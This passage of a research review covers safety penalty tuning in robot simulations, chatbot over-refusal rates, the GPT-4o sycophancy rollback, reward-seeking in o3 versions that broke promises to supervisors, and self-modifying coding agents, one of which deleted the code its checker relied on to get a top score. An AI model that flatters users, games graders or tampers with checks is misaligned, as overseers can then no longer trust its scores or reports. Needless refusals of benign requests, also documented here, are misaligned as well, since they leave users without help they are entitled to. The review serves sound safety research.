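Spoor and colleagues define the best method as the one with the highest return among those that stay within the limit. By that standard, the basic rule is best in 7 of the 16 comparisons, the PID rule in 6 and the fixed weight in 2. In the remaining comparison, PointGoal at a limit of 25, no method stays within the limit. The best method often changes with the limit, as it does in all three tasks in the table.

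The basic rule kept harm near the limit most reliably. Its average harm was between 78% and 111% of the limit in all 16 comparisons, compared with 2% to 127% for the fixed weight and 41% to 275% for the PID rule. The fixed weight did badly partly because the researchers read it off a smoothed curve, and partly because runs with the same weight can turn out very differently. A rule can correct for such differences only if it measures harm during the run. In the Ant task at a limit of 25, robots with the fixed weight had an average return of −2,602, compared with more than 3,300 for both automatic rules.

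The best fixed weight also varied between tasks. At a limit of 25, it was 0.73 for PointPush and 4.33 for PointButton, even though the researchers had rescaled training so that a weight of 1 gave return and harm equal influence in every task. A developer couldn't simply reuse one task's weight for another.

The PID rule probably failed in PointGoal at a limit of 10 more because of its settings than its design. For each unit of excess harm, the running total added 0.0001 to the PID weight at each update, while the basic rule added 0.035, or 350 times as much. Harm ended about 17 above the limit. If the weight changed once per batch of 20,000 steps, an excess of 17 throughout the run would have raised it only from 1 to about 4, below the estimated right weight of 4.67. Spoor and colleagues tested only this setting, with no derivative term, and say a broader search would be useful.

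Other evidence on PID control is mixed. Stooke and colleagues found that the proportional term reduced violations over a wide range of step sizes in four tasks. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between the PID and basic rules, even after considerable tuning. With PID control, the developer also has to search for several settings instead of one weight.

### How the limit affects the result

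In PointGoal at a limit of 10, the PID rule's return was more than three times the basic rule's, but its harm was nearly three times the limit. The fixed weight for the looser limit of 25 earned slightly more with slightly less harm (a return of 23.80 and harm of 25.48), so the PID robots had ended up near a different point on the same trade-off curve rather than finding a better way to drive.

That point looks attractive because of the slope of the curve. Between the results of the fixed weights for the two limits, return rose by about 1.06 units for each extra unit of harm. Between the fixed weight's result at the looser limit and the PID rule's, it rose by only about 0.17. Exceeding a limit of 10 therefore adds much more return than exceeding a limit of 25 by the same amount, so comparing methods by return alone would strongly favor one that exceeds the stricter limit.

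The slope also determines how much return robots lose under a stricter limit. The fixed-weight robots lost about three-quarters of their return when PointGoal's limit was tightened from 25 to 10. In PointCircle, where the robot circles inside a boundary, the same change cut the PID robots' harm from 23.37 to 4.10 and reduced their return by only 10%. The curve for Hopper, a one-legged robot, is steep below a harm of about 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again. A limit of 25 can therefore be severe in one task and mild in another, so whoever sets it needs to know the curve. Spoor and colleagues recommend testing methods at limits from both steep and flat regions. Drawing the curves took 2,000 of their 2,480 runs, which would be too many to be feasible for a large language model.

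An average within the limit can also include individual runs that exceed it. With a limit of 25, the PID rule kept HalfCheetah's average harm at 16.76, but the standard deviation was 28.28. Since harm can't be negative, at least one of the ten robots must have been well over the limit. Spoor and colleagues ask whether developers should train to a stricter limit than the one they need. That would help, but it would sacrifice the most return where the curve is steep.

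### Later controllers

Two methods from 2026 are designed to remove the delay that causes the oscillations. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), a technique from engineering. The controller estimates how much of the change in harm comes from causes other than the weight, such as noise or the robot's own learning, and corrects for it. It also tightens the limit gradually, starting from the robot's current level of harm, so that a large initial excess doesn't sharply raise the weight.

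With PPO, a common training algorithm, a simulated racing car exceeded its limit during 81% of training under the basic rule, 72% under PID and 47% under ADRC. With DDPG, another algorithm, the figures were 71%, 72% and 68%, so the gain depends heavily on the training algorithm. In a separate test, removing the gradual tightening raised the violation rate from 33% to 65%. The method thus reduces violations over the whole of training by tolerating some at the start. Those early violations are harmless in a simulator but would mean real collisions for a car learning on a road.

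A single weight also penalizes harm equally everywhere, so the robot can end up too cautious on open ground and not cautious enough near an obstacle. In *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead train a neural network that sets a separate weight for each situation. Earlier networks of this kind oscillated even more than single weights, because raising the penalty at a hazard also raised it in safe places nearby. A network could also lose the penalty for a hazard once the robot stopped going there.

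Their method, ALaM, adds a penalty that grows with the square of the violation and takes effect at once, before the weight has adjusted. It also calculates a target weight for each situation and trains the network to match it. Across eight tasks, ALaM gave the best overall combination of return and harm among the methods tested, with steadier training. The weights it learned also make physical sense, because they rise around an obstacle as the robot speeds up and needs more room to brake.

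ALaM is designed to keep robots safe in every situation, so that safe behavior in one can't offset harm in another. But the researchers relaxed the requirement from zero harm to a tolerance of 0.1 to avoid making the robots overly cautious. People still decided how much harm was acceptable, even though each situation had its own weight.

### Adjusting the weight after training

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that keeps adjusting the penalty weight during use, whereas the inference-time method of Chittepu and colleagues fixes it before deployment. The robots learn in context, meaning that the trained network stays fixed and the robot improves at an unfamiliar task by drawing on a record of its earlier attempts. A second part of the network predicts the immediate harm of each possible action, and the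 penalty weight makes actions with high predicted harm less likely.

The weight starts at zero and can't rise above a cap. After every attempt, the basic rule updates the weight by comparing the harm with a budget, the limit for one attempt. To set the cap, the researchers tried fixed weights on training tasks. They chose the largest weight for which the robots kept at least 75% of their no-penalty return at that weight and at every smaller one tested.

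This rule sets a minimum level of performance, which takes priority over the harm budget. If a new task requires a weight above the cap, the robot will exceed the budget however much harm it observes. The cap may rarely have applied here, since the average weight on the training tasks peaked at 25% to 46% of it. But the 75% figure, though it looks like a technical setting, is a judgment about how much performance to give up for safety. A developer who cared more about harm could have chosen 50%, or set no minimum.

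Compared with a weight of zero, the adaptive weight lowered the same robots' average harm in four of five environments. In CarGoal, a navigation task, harm fell from 14.28 to 11.80, the share of attempts over budget fell from 20.1% to 16.4%, and the success rate fell from 50.6% to 46.1%. In Ant, the share of attempts over budget fell from 21.0% to 18.4%, but average harm rose from 3.54 to 4.08 because the violations were larger. Kwon and colleagues also measured only the harm above the budget, which rose from 1.56 to 2.23 per attempt.

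The adaptive weight also led to less harm than a fixed weight in four environments, but this is weaker evidence for adaptation itself. In three of the four, the adaptive weight peaked above the fixed value on the training tasks, so the robots may have been safer because the penalty was heavier. The researchers did not test a fixed weight equal to the adaptive weight's average. They also give no guarantee that robots will stay within budget, partly because the network predicts only the harm of the next step, not later harm. The weight starts at zero and can rise only after an attempt has gone over budget.

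### Leaving the weight to an optimizer outside the simulator

These experiments support leaving the penalty weight to an optimizer when people have already chosen a harm measure and a limit. The right weight varies too much between tasks for anyone to guess, and a simple automatic rule usually finished training with harm near the limit. Developers would still need to measure the harm of each finished system and reject those over the limit, because individual runs vary and even the better controllers spent much of training over the limit.

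Automatic penalty tuning is easier in a simulator than in a chatbot because the simulator records exactly when a robot enters a hazard. Safe RLHF relies instead on a learned harm score, which rated advice to call a locksmith as unsafe. The robot tasks also have simple, repeatable harms, so they can't show whether a weight tuned on common violations would protect against a rare catastrophe.

Mistakes during training in a simulator hurt no one. Ji and colleagues expect that more training will move out of simulators because the real world, including the people in it, is hard to simulate. An overshoot that is only a bump on the training curve in PointGoal could then injure someone before the penalty weight rises.

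## Chatbots that refused too much or agreed too much

Chatbot developers have no simulator to count every harm, and they have made both false rejections and false approvals. Many chatbots refuse to answer harmless questions. In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that encouraged users' harmful plans because users liked agreement. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of what had gone wrong.

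### How often chatbots refuse harmless requests

Researchers measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, by collecting questions that sound dangerous but aren't and counting how many a model declines. *XSTest* (2023), the first test set made for this purpose, contains 250 such questions. Several leading models of the time refused many of them, apparently because the models were too sensitive to particular words. An early version of Meta's Llama 2 dismissed the question of how to blow up a balloon as "not meaningful". A later set, OR-Bench, has 80,000 questions. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) reports that among 32 models tested on OR-Bench, those with stronger safety alignment tended to refuse more harmless questions.

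Newer models rarely fail XSTest, but they still fail on harder test sets. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested six models on public test sets in August 2026 and counted a response as a refusal only when two other language models both classified it as one. The first three sets in the table contain harmless requests, and HarmBench contains harmful ones.

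| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, refusals by the model | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% | 59.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, with classifier blocks | 1.6% | 23.6% | 28.7% | 94.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% | 71.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% | 94.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% | 91.6% |
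| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% | 82.2% |

Models that refuse more HarmBench prompts also tend to refuse more OR-Bench-Hard prompts. Opus 5 fits this pattern once blocks by Anthropic's separate classifier count as refusals. The table may understate how safe some models are, because a vague or partial answer to a harmful request doesn't count as a refusal.

On OR-Bench-Hard, the classifier accounted for 74% of Opus 5's refusals. Retraining the model with a lower penalty weight would not remove those refusals. Measured refusal rates also depend on how refusals are counted. Searching only for typical refusal phrases would have put GPT-5 mini's rate across all the test sets at 32.8% instead of 20.9%, because the model often opens with such a phrase and then answers.

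General test sets can also miss problems in a single field. Weidener and colleagues, who work for the company Applied Scientific Intelligence, wrote 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions labeled benign, borderline and dual-use. The benign version might ask for a protein that binds to an ordinary human protein, the borderline version for one that binds to a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, and the dual-use version for one that binds to a bacterial toxin. In May 2026, they gave each version to 19 models five times.

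Refusals of the benign versions ranged from 0% for several models to 91.5% for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.3% of them, and its successor, Opus 4.7, refused 76.6%. Both refused every dual-use version, so on this test the added caution only increased refusals of benign versions. To score how well a model tells the versions apart, the researchers subtracted its benign refusal rate from its dual-use refusal rate. Opus 4.6 scored about 0.67 and Opus 4.7 about 0.23. Grok 4.20, from Elon Musk's company xAI, scored highest at 0.79, refusing 3.0% of the benign versions and 81.7% of the dual-use ones.

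This score counts refusing a dual-use version as correct, which is debatable because a protein that binds to a toxin could be the start of a treatment. The researchers therefore also wrote 15 requests with an openly harmful aim. Grok 4.20 and all four Claude models refused these every time. DeepSeek V3.2, which had refused none of the benign versions, refused them only 1.3% of the time.

A penalty weight that falls when harm is below its limit might have kept Opus 4.7 from refusing too much if the added refusals came from the model's training, but they may have come from elsewhere. Nearly all of the Claude refusals cited safety policy, and Weidener and colleagues think they more likely came from a filter applying a few standard templates than from case-by-case reasoning. People, not the optimizer that trains the model, decide how strict such a filter is.

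The problem has continued in newer models. *GlobeBench* (2026) tests the ability of 20 models to simulate environments in text, not their safety. Four Claude models produced all 3,696 refusals by providers. Claude Fable 5 refused 80% of its items and the newer Claude Opus 5.5 refused 41%. Claude Fable 5.1 refused 71% of the items about code but only 3% of those about games. This would fit a cybersecurity safeguard reacting to code, though the counts alone can't confirm that.

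### Judging the answer instead of the request

OpenAI used to train its models to decide whether a request was acceptable and then either comply or refuse. In August 2025 it described a replacement called safe completions, which it had used to train GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the old method's weakness with two requests for technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material. OpenAI's earlier model o3 answered in full when the request read like an engineering problem and refused when the wording was blunter, although both requests asked for the same dangerous details.

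Under the new method, training scores the answer. The model first learns from examples of three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that explains itself and offers alternatives. Reinforcement learning then rewards each answer with

*r* = *h* × *s*

where *h* is helpfulness and *s* is compliance with OpenAI's safety policy, both between 0 and 1. Useful alternatives also count as helpful. The invented scores below show how this works for a risky request.

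| Answer | *h* | *s* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| General explanation | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Refusal with alternatives | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The optimizer moves the model towards the general explanation. Rewards for correct refusals would have treated the last two answers alike.

Unlike Safe RLHF, this formula has neither a limit nor a separate penalty weight. A small loss of safety lowers the reward in proportion to *h*, so the penalty is heaviest for the most helpful answers. But the formula doesn't rule out violations. If the policy classed the full instructions as a minor breach and people scored them 0.8 for safety, their reward would be 0.8, higher than that of the general explanation. The amount of borderline material the model learns to give therefore depends on how severely people score it.

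OpenAI's staff also changed what counted as a violation. Under the old policy on wrongdoing, the model had to refuse anything that resembled a request for advice or instructions. Under the new one, the test is whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. A model may now describe car thieves' common methods in broad terms, for example, but it should still refuse a user who states an intention to cause harm.

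Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in safety method, and tested them on about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users. The version trained with safe completions gave safer answers when the user's intent was unclear. Otherwise the two were about equally safe, except that the safe-completion version did slightly worse on malicious requests about illicit acts. Among safe answers, its answers were slightly more helpful for benign and unclear requests, and scored more than one point higher on a four-point helpfulness scale for malicious ones. Part of the gain on malicious requests comes from the scale, on which a bare refusal gets the lowest score and safety advice gets a higher one.

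Human reviewers working without OpenAI's policy reached similar conclusions. They rated 90% of the new version's answers safe, compared with 87% of the old version's, and found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. GPT-5 also beat o3 on both safety and helpfulness, although those models differ in much more than safety training. On biology requests, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

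The controlled comparison is good evidence that the method improved the trade-off between safety and helpfulness. People wrote the policy, chose the formula and supplied the examples, and the optimizer learned which kind of answer scored highest. A self-adjusting weight could have replaced the formula, but not the examples of general answers. Those examples may have mattered a great deal, because the tool-using agents in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* did not find comparable middle options through optimization alone.

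OpenAI's later models still refuse harmless requests. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of the benign protein tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 26.3% of FalseReject prompts. Other researchers have tried to improve the content of refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for instance, describes a way to steer a model towards explanations and constructive alternatives without changing which requests it refuses.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

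On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, citing Bloomberg, describes a user who posed as someone with an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, which ChatGPT wrote.

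OpenAI trains its chatbots on several reward signals, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and in line with the company's published principles, and whether users like it. Staff choose the signals and how much each one counts. For this update, they added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favor agreeable answers.

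An invented example shows how a modest change in weights can have this effect. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If feedback counts for 30% of the total, the frank answer scores higher, at 0.71 to 0.62. If it counts for 50%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.70 to 0.65. Above about 43%, the optimizer pushes the model towards flattery, even if the primary signal still counts for more than half.

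Before the release, the model generally did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in an A/B test, in which a small share of users tried the new version. But the A/B test was a poor check for sycophancy because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback the model had just been trained to get. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users.

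Some of the expert testers who talk with each new model before launch reported that the updated model's behavior "felt" slightly off. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time, and several testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the favorable numbers and released the update because the users in the A/B test liked it. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

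OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the company could see from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

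In its second explanation, published on May 2, OpenAI announced new release rules. Behavior problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality can now block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B results look good. OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, offer an optional early trial of some updates, and describe each update's known limitations. The rule on blocking launches is most relevant to the April decision, because it lets people overrule a favorable score for a reason that nobody has yet quantified.

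### Harm that the score leaves out

In training, OpenAI treated user approval as a proxy for a good answer. The proxy is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, sycophantic models exploit quirks in human evaluators to look preferable without improving their answers. Drug regulators face a similar problem when they judge a treatment by a laboratory measurement instead of by how long patients live.

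Suppose training maximizes

*w*₁*S*₁ + *w*₂*S*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*S*ₙ

where each *S* is a signal and each *w* is its weight. A harm that affects none of the signals has, in effect, a weight of zero. The optimizer will accept any amount of it in return for the smallest gain in the total. If the harm also raises one of the signals, as flattery raises user ratings, the optimizer will actively increase it.

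A self-adjusting penalty weight would not have prevented the GPT-4o episode, because OpenAI's release process had no measure of sycophancy for the penalty to act on. If OpenAI had measured sycophancy and set a limit on it, the weight would have risen as the feedback signal pulled the model towards flattery. It would also have corrected for the other changes, even if no one had foreseen how they would combine. But a simple test before launch could have caught the problem too. In either case, OpenAI would have had to decide to measure sycophancy, because an optimizer with a fixed list of signals doesn't add new ones.

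### Models that follow the grader

Even a good measure can fail if the model learns to satisfy whatever scores it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. In one example, a user asked an unreleased version of o3 for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt revealed that an automatic grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

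Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that does whatever its grader rewards and one that does what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. To tell the two apart, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, changed what a model had learned about its grader. They trained two copies on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one coding style and users preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Neither style was better, and the documents never described how an AI model behaved.

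The measure of reward-seeking is how much more often the first copy used a given style than the second:

gap = rate(grader prefers it, users don't) − rate(users prefer it, grader doesn't)

A positive gap means the model favors the grader's preference. The researchers made the preferences conflict because, in early trials that stated only one party's preference, models inferred that everyone else shared it.

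The researchers checked the method on three models, one trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, every gap pointed to the right party. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that model.

They then tested four versions of o3 saved at different stages of a single reinforcement learning run, which trained for capability, with no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in the grader's favor grew from the early version to the late one. Gaps between pairs that didn't include the grader, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

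A further experiment looked at honesty instead of code style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the full paper on the study, reports how often two of the o3 versions broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
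|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise at nearly the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the documents in which the grader rewarded finishing hardly changed its behavior. Documents in which the grader rewarded honesty almost stopped the deception. Someone who saw only the 9% might have concluded that the model was honest. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

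The researchers also tested a model that Redwood Research, a safety research group, had trained in a setting where it learned to cheat on programming tests. Its average gap on one coding style was 86 points, up from 33 for the original model. For a second cheating model, the gap rose less, from 2 to 15 points.

These results show that reward-seeking can grow during training, but the evidence comes from one training run of one model family, mostly on short coding tasks. The versions of o3 had no safety training, so the rates don't describe the model OpenAI released. The extra training on documents could also have changed the models in unintended ways, although the researchers argue that flaws in the documents can't explain why the late version differed from the early one.

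People chose the tasks and graders in the o3 run, and the optimizer raised the scores. The researchers suspect that the model learned to follow the grader because doing so earns high scores in almost any task. A self-adjusting penalty weight would not remove this tendency, because the weight also depends on a grader. If a model behaved well only where it expected to be graded, measured harm would stay below the limit and the weight would fall, whatever the model did elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues therefore recommend that developers test for reward-seeking throughout training, while they can still compare early and late versions of the same model.

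## Self-modifying systems that screen their own changes

In the cases so far, an optimizer adjusted a model during a training run that people had set up. Some AI systems propose changes to their own code, instructions or parameters, and a gate, usually a set of tests, accepts or rejects each one. Accepted changes remain in the system as it develops its next proposal, so one mistaken approval can affect every later proposal.

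Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* (2003) describes a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is good. Nobody can produce such proofs for most changes to today's AI systems, so their builders rely on tests, which sometimes err. These tests have to let improvements through without eventually letting through a dangerous change.

### Limiting total risk without stopping improvement

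Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, turns this into two conditions. Let δₙ be the false approval rate at step *n*, and let TPRₙ, the true positive rate, be the chance that the gate accepts the *n*th change if it is safe. The conditions are

Σ δₙ < ∞ and Σ TPRₙ = ∞

The first condition keeps total risk finite. Suppose a gate accepts 1% of unsafe changes and never becomes stricter. If its errors are independent, it has a 0.004% chance of rejecting 1,000 unsafe proposals in a row, and in an endless series it will certainly accept one. If its false approval rate for the *n*th unsafe proposal is instead 0.01/*n*², the rates add up to about 0.016 over an endless series, and the chance of never accepting an unsafe change stays above 98%.

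A gate could meet the first condition by rejecting every change. The second condition rules this out by requiring the expected number of accepted improvements to grow without end.

Scrivens proves that the two conditions usually conflict when a gate classifies changes by their measurable features and some unsafe changes look like safe ones. The proof uses a bound of the form

TPRₙ ≤ *C* × δₙ^β

where *C* and β depend on how much the two kinds of change overlap, and β is less than 1. For a moderate overlap, *C* can be 2.72 and β can be 2/3. If the false approval rate falls as 1/*n*², the acceptance rate for safe changes can then be no higher than 2.72/*n*^(4/3). Added up over infinitely many steps, this comes to less than 10. The system could propose safe changes forever, and the gate would be expected to accept fewer than ten of them. The same conflict arises whenever the false approval rate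 falls at least as fast as 1/*n*^*p* for some *p* above 1, provided that the overlap meets a technical condition.

### What a gate can accept from a million changes

Scrivens also calculates the most that such a gate can achieve over a fixed number of changes. Suppose the gate gives every change a safety score. The scores of unsafe changes follow a bell curve with an average of 0, and those of safe changes follow one with an average of Δ. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1, so Δ measures how well the scores separate safe changes from unsafe ones. The best possible gate accepts everything above a cut-off, which gives

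TPR = Φ(Φ⁻¹(δ) + Δ)

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation. For a given total risk budget, the gate accepts the largest number of safe changes if it divides the budget equally among all the proposals.

With a million changes and a total risk budget of 1, δ is one in a million. The cut-off must then be 4.75 standard deviations above the average unsafe change. If Δ is 1, that is 3.75 standard deviations above the average safe change. Only about 0.0087% of safe changes score that high, so about 87 improvements pass even if all million proposals are safe. The table gives the results for fewer changes with the same budget and separation.

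| Proposed changes | False approval rate | Safe changes accepted | Most improvements expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 9.24% | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.83% | 18.3 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.33% | 32.7 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.055% | 54.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0087% | 87.2 |

Ten thousand times as many proposals yield only about nine times as many improvements. A budget of 1 is also not especially strict. If all million proposals were unsafe, the gate would accept one on average, with a 63% chance of accepting at least one. Tightening the budget to 0.01 would reduce the improvements from 87 to about 2.

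The ceiling depends even more on the separation, Δ. With a million changes and a budget of 1, it rises from 87 improvements at Δ = 1 to about 2,950 at Δ = 2 and 40,000 at Δ = 3. But Scrivens reports measured separations of only 0.059 to 0.091 in three physical systems. At those values, the ceiling is between one and two improvements per million changes, barely better than accepting one change at random.

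A gate that adapts over time has the same limit. It might become stricter after an unsafe change slips through and looser after a long safe period, much as a self-adjusting penalty weight rises and falls. Scrivens stresses that adaptation only chooses a point on the curve and does not move the curve. Learning can improve a badly designed gate, but only up to the curve. With Δ = 1, tightening the false approval rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million cuts the share of safe changes accepted from 0.33% to 0.0087%, whether a person or an algorithm does the tightening.

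### Gates that prove safety

Scrivens's alternative is a gate that accepts a change only when it can prove the change is safe. The main example starts with a robot controller people have already verified on a list of scenarios. Let *m* be the closest the robot comes to any obstacle, and let *L* be the furthest its path can shift per unit of change in the controller's parameters. The gate accepts any new parameters within *m*/*L* of the verified ones. If the robot always clears obstacles by at least 10 cm and each unit of change shifts its path by at most 5 cm, every change smaller than 2 units is safe.

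As long as *m* and *L* are correct, this gate makes no false approvals, so it can accept a steady share of changes forever without using up a risk budget. Scrivens contrasts the 87 improvements that a classifier could accept from a million changes with about 500,000 for a proof-based gate, a figure that assumes the gate accepts half of all changes. Its measured acceptance rates were lower, at 28.6% for a controller with 240 parameters and 35.2% for GPT-2, an early language model. At those rates, it would accept 286,000 and 352,000 changes, still thousands of times more than 87.

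However, an accepted change isn't necessarily an improvement. This gate accepts only changes within a fixed distance of the original system, and going further requires verifying a new starting point. Under Scrivens's formal bounds, the safe region around a 7-billion-parameter language model the size of Qwen-7B has room for only about two training steps. The gate would accept nearly all tiny changes and almost no large ones, so the acceptance rate also depends on the size of the proposals.

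The comparison also overstates the difference between proof and classification. The safe region contains no unsafe changes, so the overlap that the impossibility proof assumes doesn't exist there. A classifier given each change's distance from the verified controller could apply the same rule. The proof-based gate does better because it has better evidence, which would also improve a classifier.

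A proof also requires an exact definition of "safe". For the robot, "safe" means avoiding the obstacles in the listed scenarios, so the proof doesn't cover any others. For GPT-2, Scrivens defined it as keeping perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, below twice its starting value. A language model could stay within that limit and still help someone build a weapon. Developers can't use this kind of gate to prevent a harm until they can define that harm precisely.

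The GPT-2 guarantee also depends on an estimate of *L*, which Scrivens obtained by sampling and then multiplied by five for safety. All 50 sampled changes inside the resulting region met the perplexity limit, but so did 92 of 100 outside it, which the gate would have falsely rejected. For systems with up to 17,408 parameters, Scrivens calculated *L* precisely enough that the guarantee does not depend on a sampled estimate.

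### Where the impossibility result stops

Some risk schedules shrink slowly enough to avoid the conflict between the two conditions. If the false approval rate falls as 1/(*n* ln² *n*), total risk stays finite, but the best classifier may still accept an unlimited number of improvements. This exception has limited practical value, because the ceiling for a fixed number of changes still applies. At Δ = 1 and a budget of 1, no schedule allows more than about 87 improvements out of a million proposals.

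The main proof also assumes stationarity, meaning that neither safe nor unsafe changes start to look different over time. A self-improving system could easily violate this assumption, for instance if its harmful changes became harder to detect as it grew more capable. Scrivens extends the result to such systems only for risk schedules that fall faster than the main proof requires. The figure of 87 assumes that the separation Δ is constant, so it would be too high or too low if Δ changed.

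The theorems cover continuous changes to parameters. They may not apply to discrete changes, such as edits to program code, or to systems that people restrict in advance to a verified set of changes. Scrivens also accepts that a classifier may be good enough for about 100 changes or fewer if the risk budget is generous. The best-known self-modifying system so far edits code, so the theorems may not apply to it. It also made only 80 changes in its main experiments, few enough that a classifier may be good enough with a generous risk budget.

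### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes that system, which replaces Schmidhuber's proofs with tests. Its coding agents are language models with tools for reading and editing code. The language model stays fixed, but an agent can rewrite the code around it. In each round, the system selects an earlier agent, which analyzes its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code. The new agent then attempts a set of programming problems. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins an archive, even if it scores poorly. Agents with higher scores are more likely to be selected in later rounds.

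After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues, up from 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The lenient gate contributed to this. Two of the best SWE-bench agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents, so a gate that required a higher score every time would have rejected them, and the best agent would not have been produced. In a comparison without the archive, each agent built only on the latest working version, and one poor change made later progress harder.

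The tests measured programming ability and set no limit on harm. Zhang and colleagues warn that if tests leave out safety, misaligned behavior could grow from one version to the next. To limit risk, they ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits and monitored the changes, and they found no evidence of harmful behavior. They also kept the procedure for selecting and archiving agents fixed, but they say they did this because their computing budget was limited, not for safety.

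In a smaller experiment, the researchers asked the system to stop its language model from pretending to use tools. The model sometimes wrote out imaginary test results, for example. Each agent was scored by a checker that relied on special markers in the agent's records of real tool use. One agent removed the code that recorded the markers, despite instructions not to change them, and received the maximum score of 2.0 although the problem remained. The best agent that reduced the problem without cheating scored 1.67, so a gate that took the highest score would have chosen the wrong agent.

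As with ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings, the score was a poor proxy. The researchers had hidden the checker's code from the agents, and they saw more of this kind of cheating when they left the code visible. But hiding it wasn't enough to protect the test, because the agent could still edit the records that the checker read.

### Robots that judge their own progress

A self-improving system may also write its own test. In *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), language models write programs to control robots and save useful code and notes for later tasks. In one part of the study, the agents practiced in a simulator without an outside judge, so they had to check their own success. One agent saved a faulty checker and kept using it. The checker passed 699 later attempts, about 91% of which had failed. That run finished with a success rate of 4.6%, compared with 15.5% and 23.6% for two similar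 runs without the checker. Three runs are too few to tell how much of the gap the checker caused.

The 91% is the share of passes that were wrong. A false approval rate is different: it is the share of failures that pass. When success is rare, the first can be much higher than the second. If 5 of 100 attempts succeed, a checker that passes those 5 and half of the 95 failures has a false approval rate of 50%, but about 90% of its passes are wrong. A checker that looks tolerable on a balanced set of examples can therefore fill an agent's memory with failures labeled as successes.

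Wang and colleagues measured the final results with a separate judge that tested each program from starting positions the agent had never seen and ignored the program's own claims of success. Some agents still got around the separation, for example by reading object shapes from the simulator's files.

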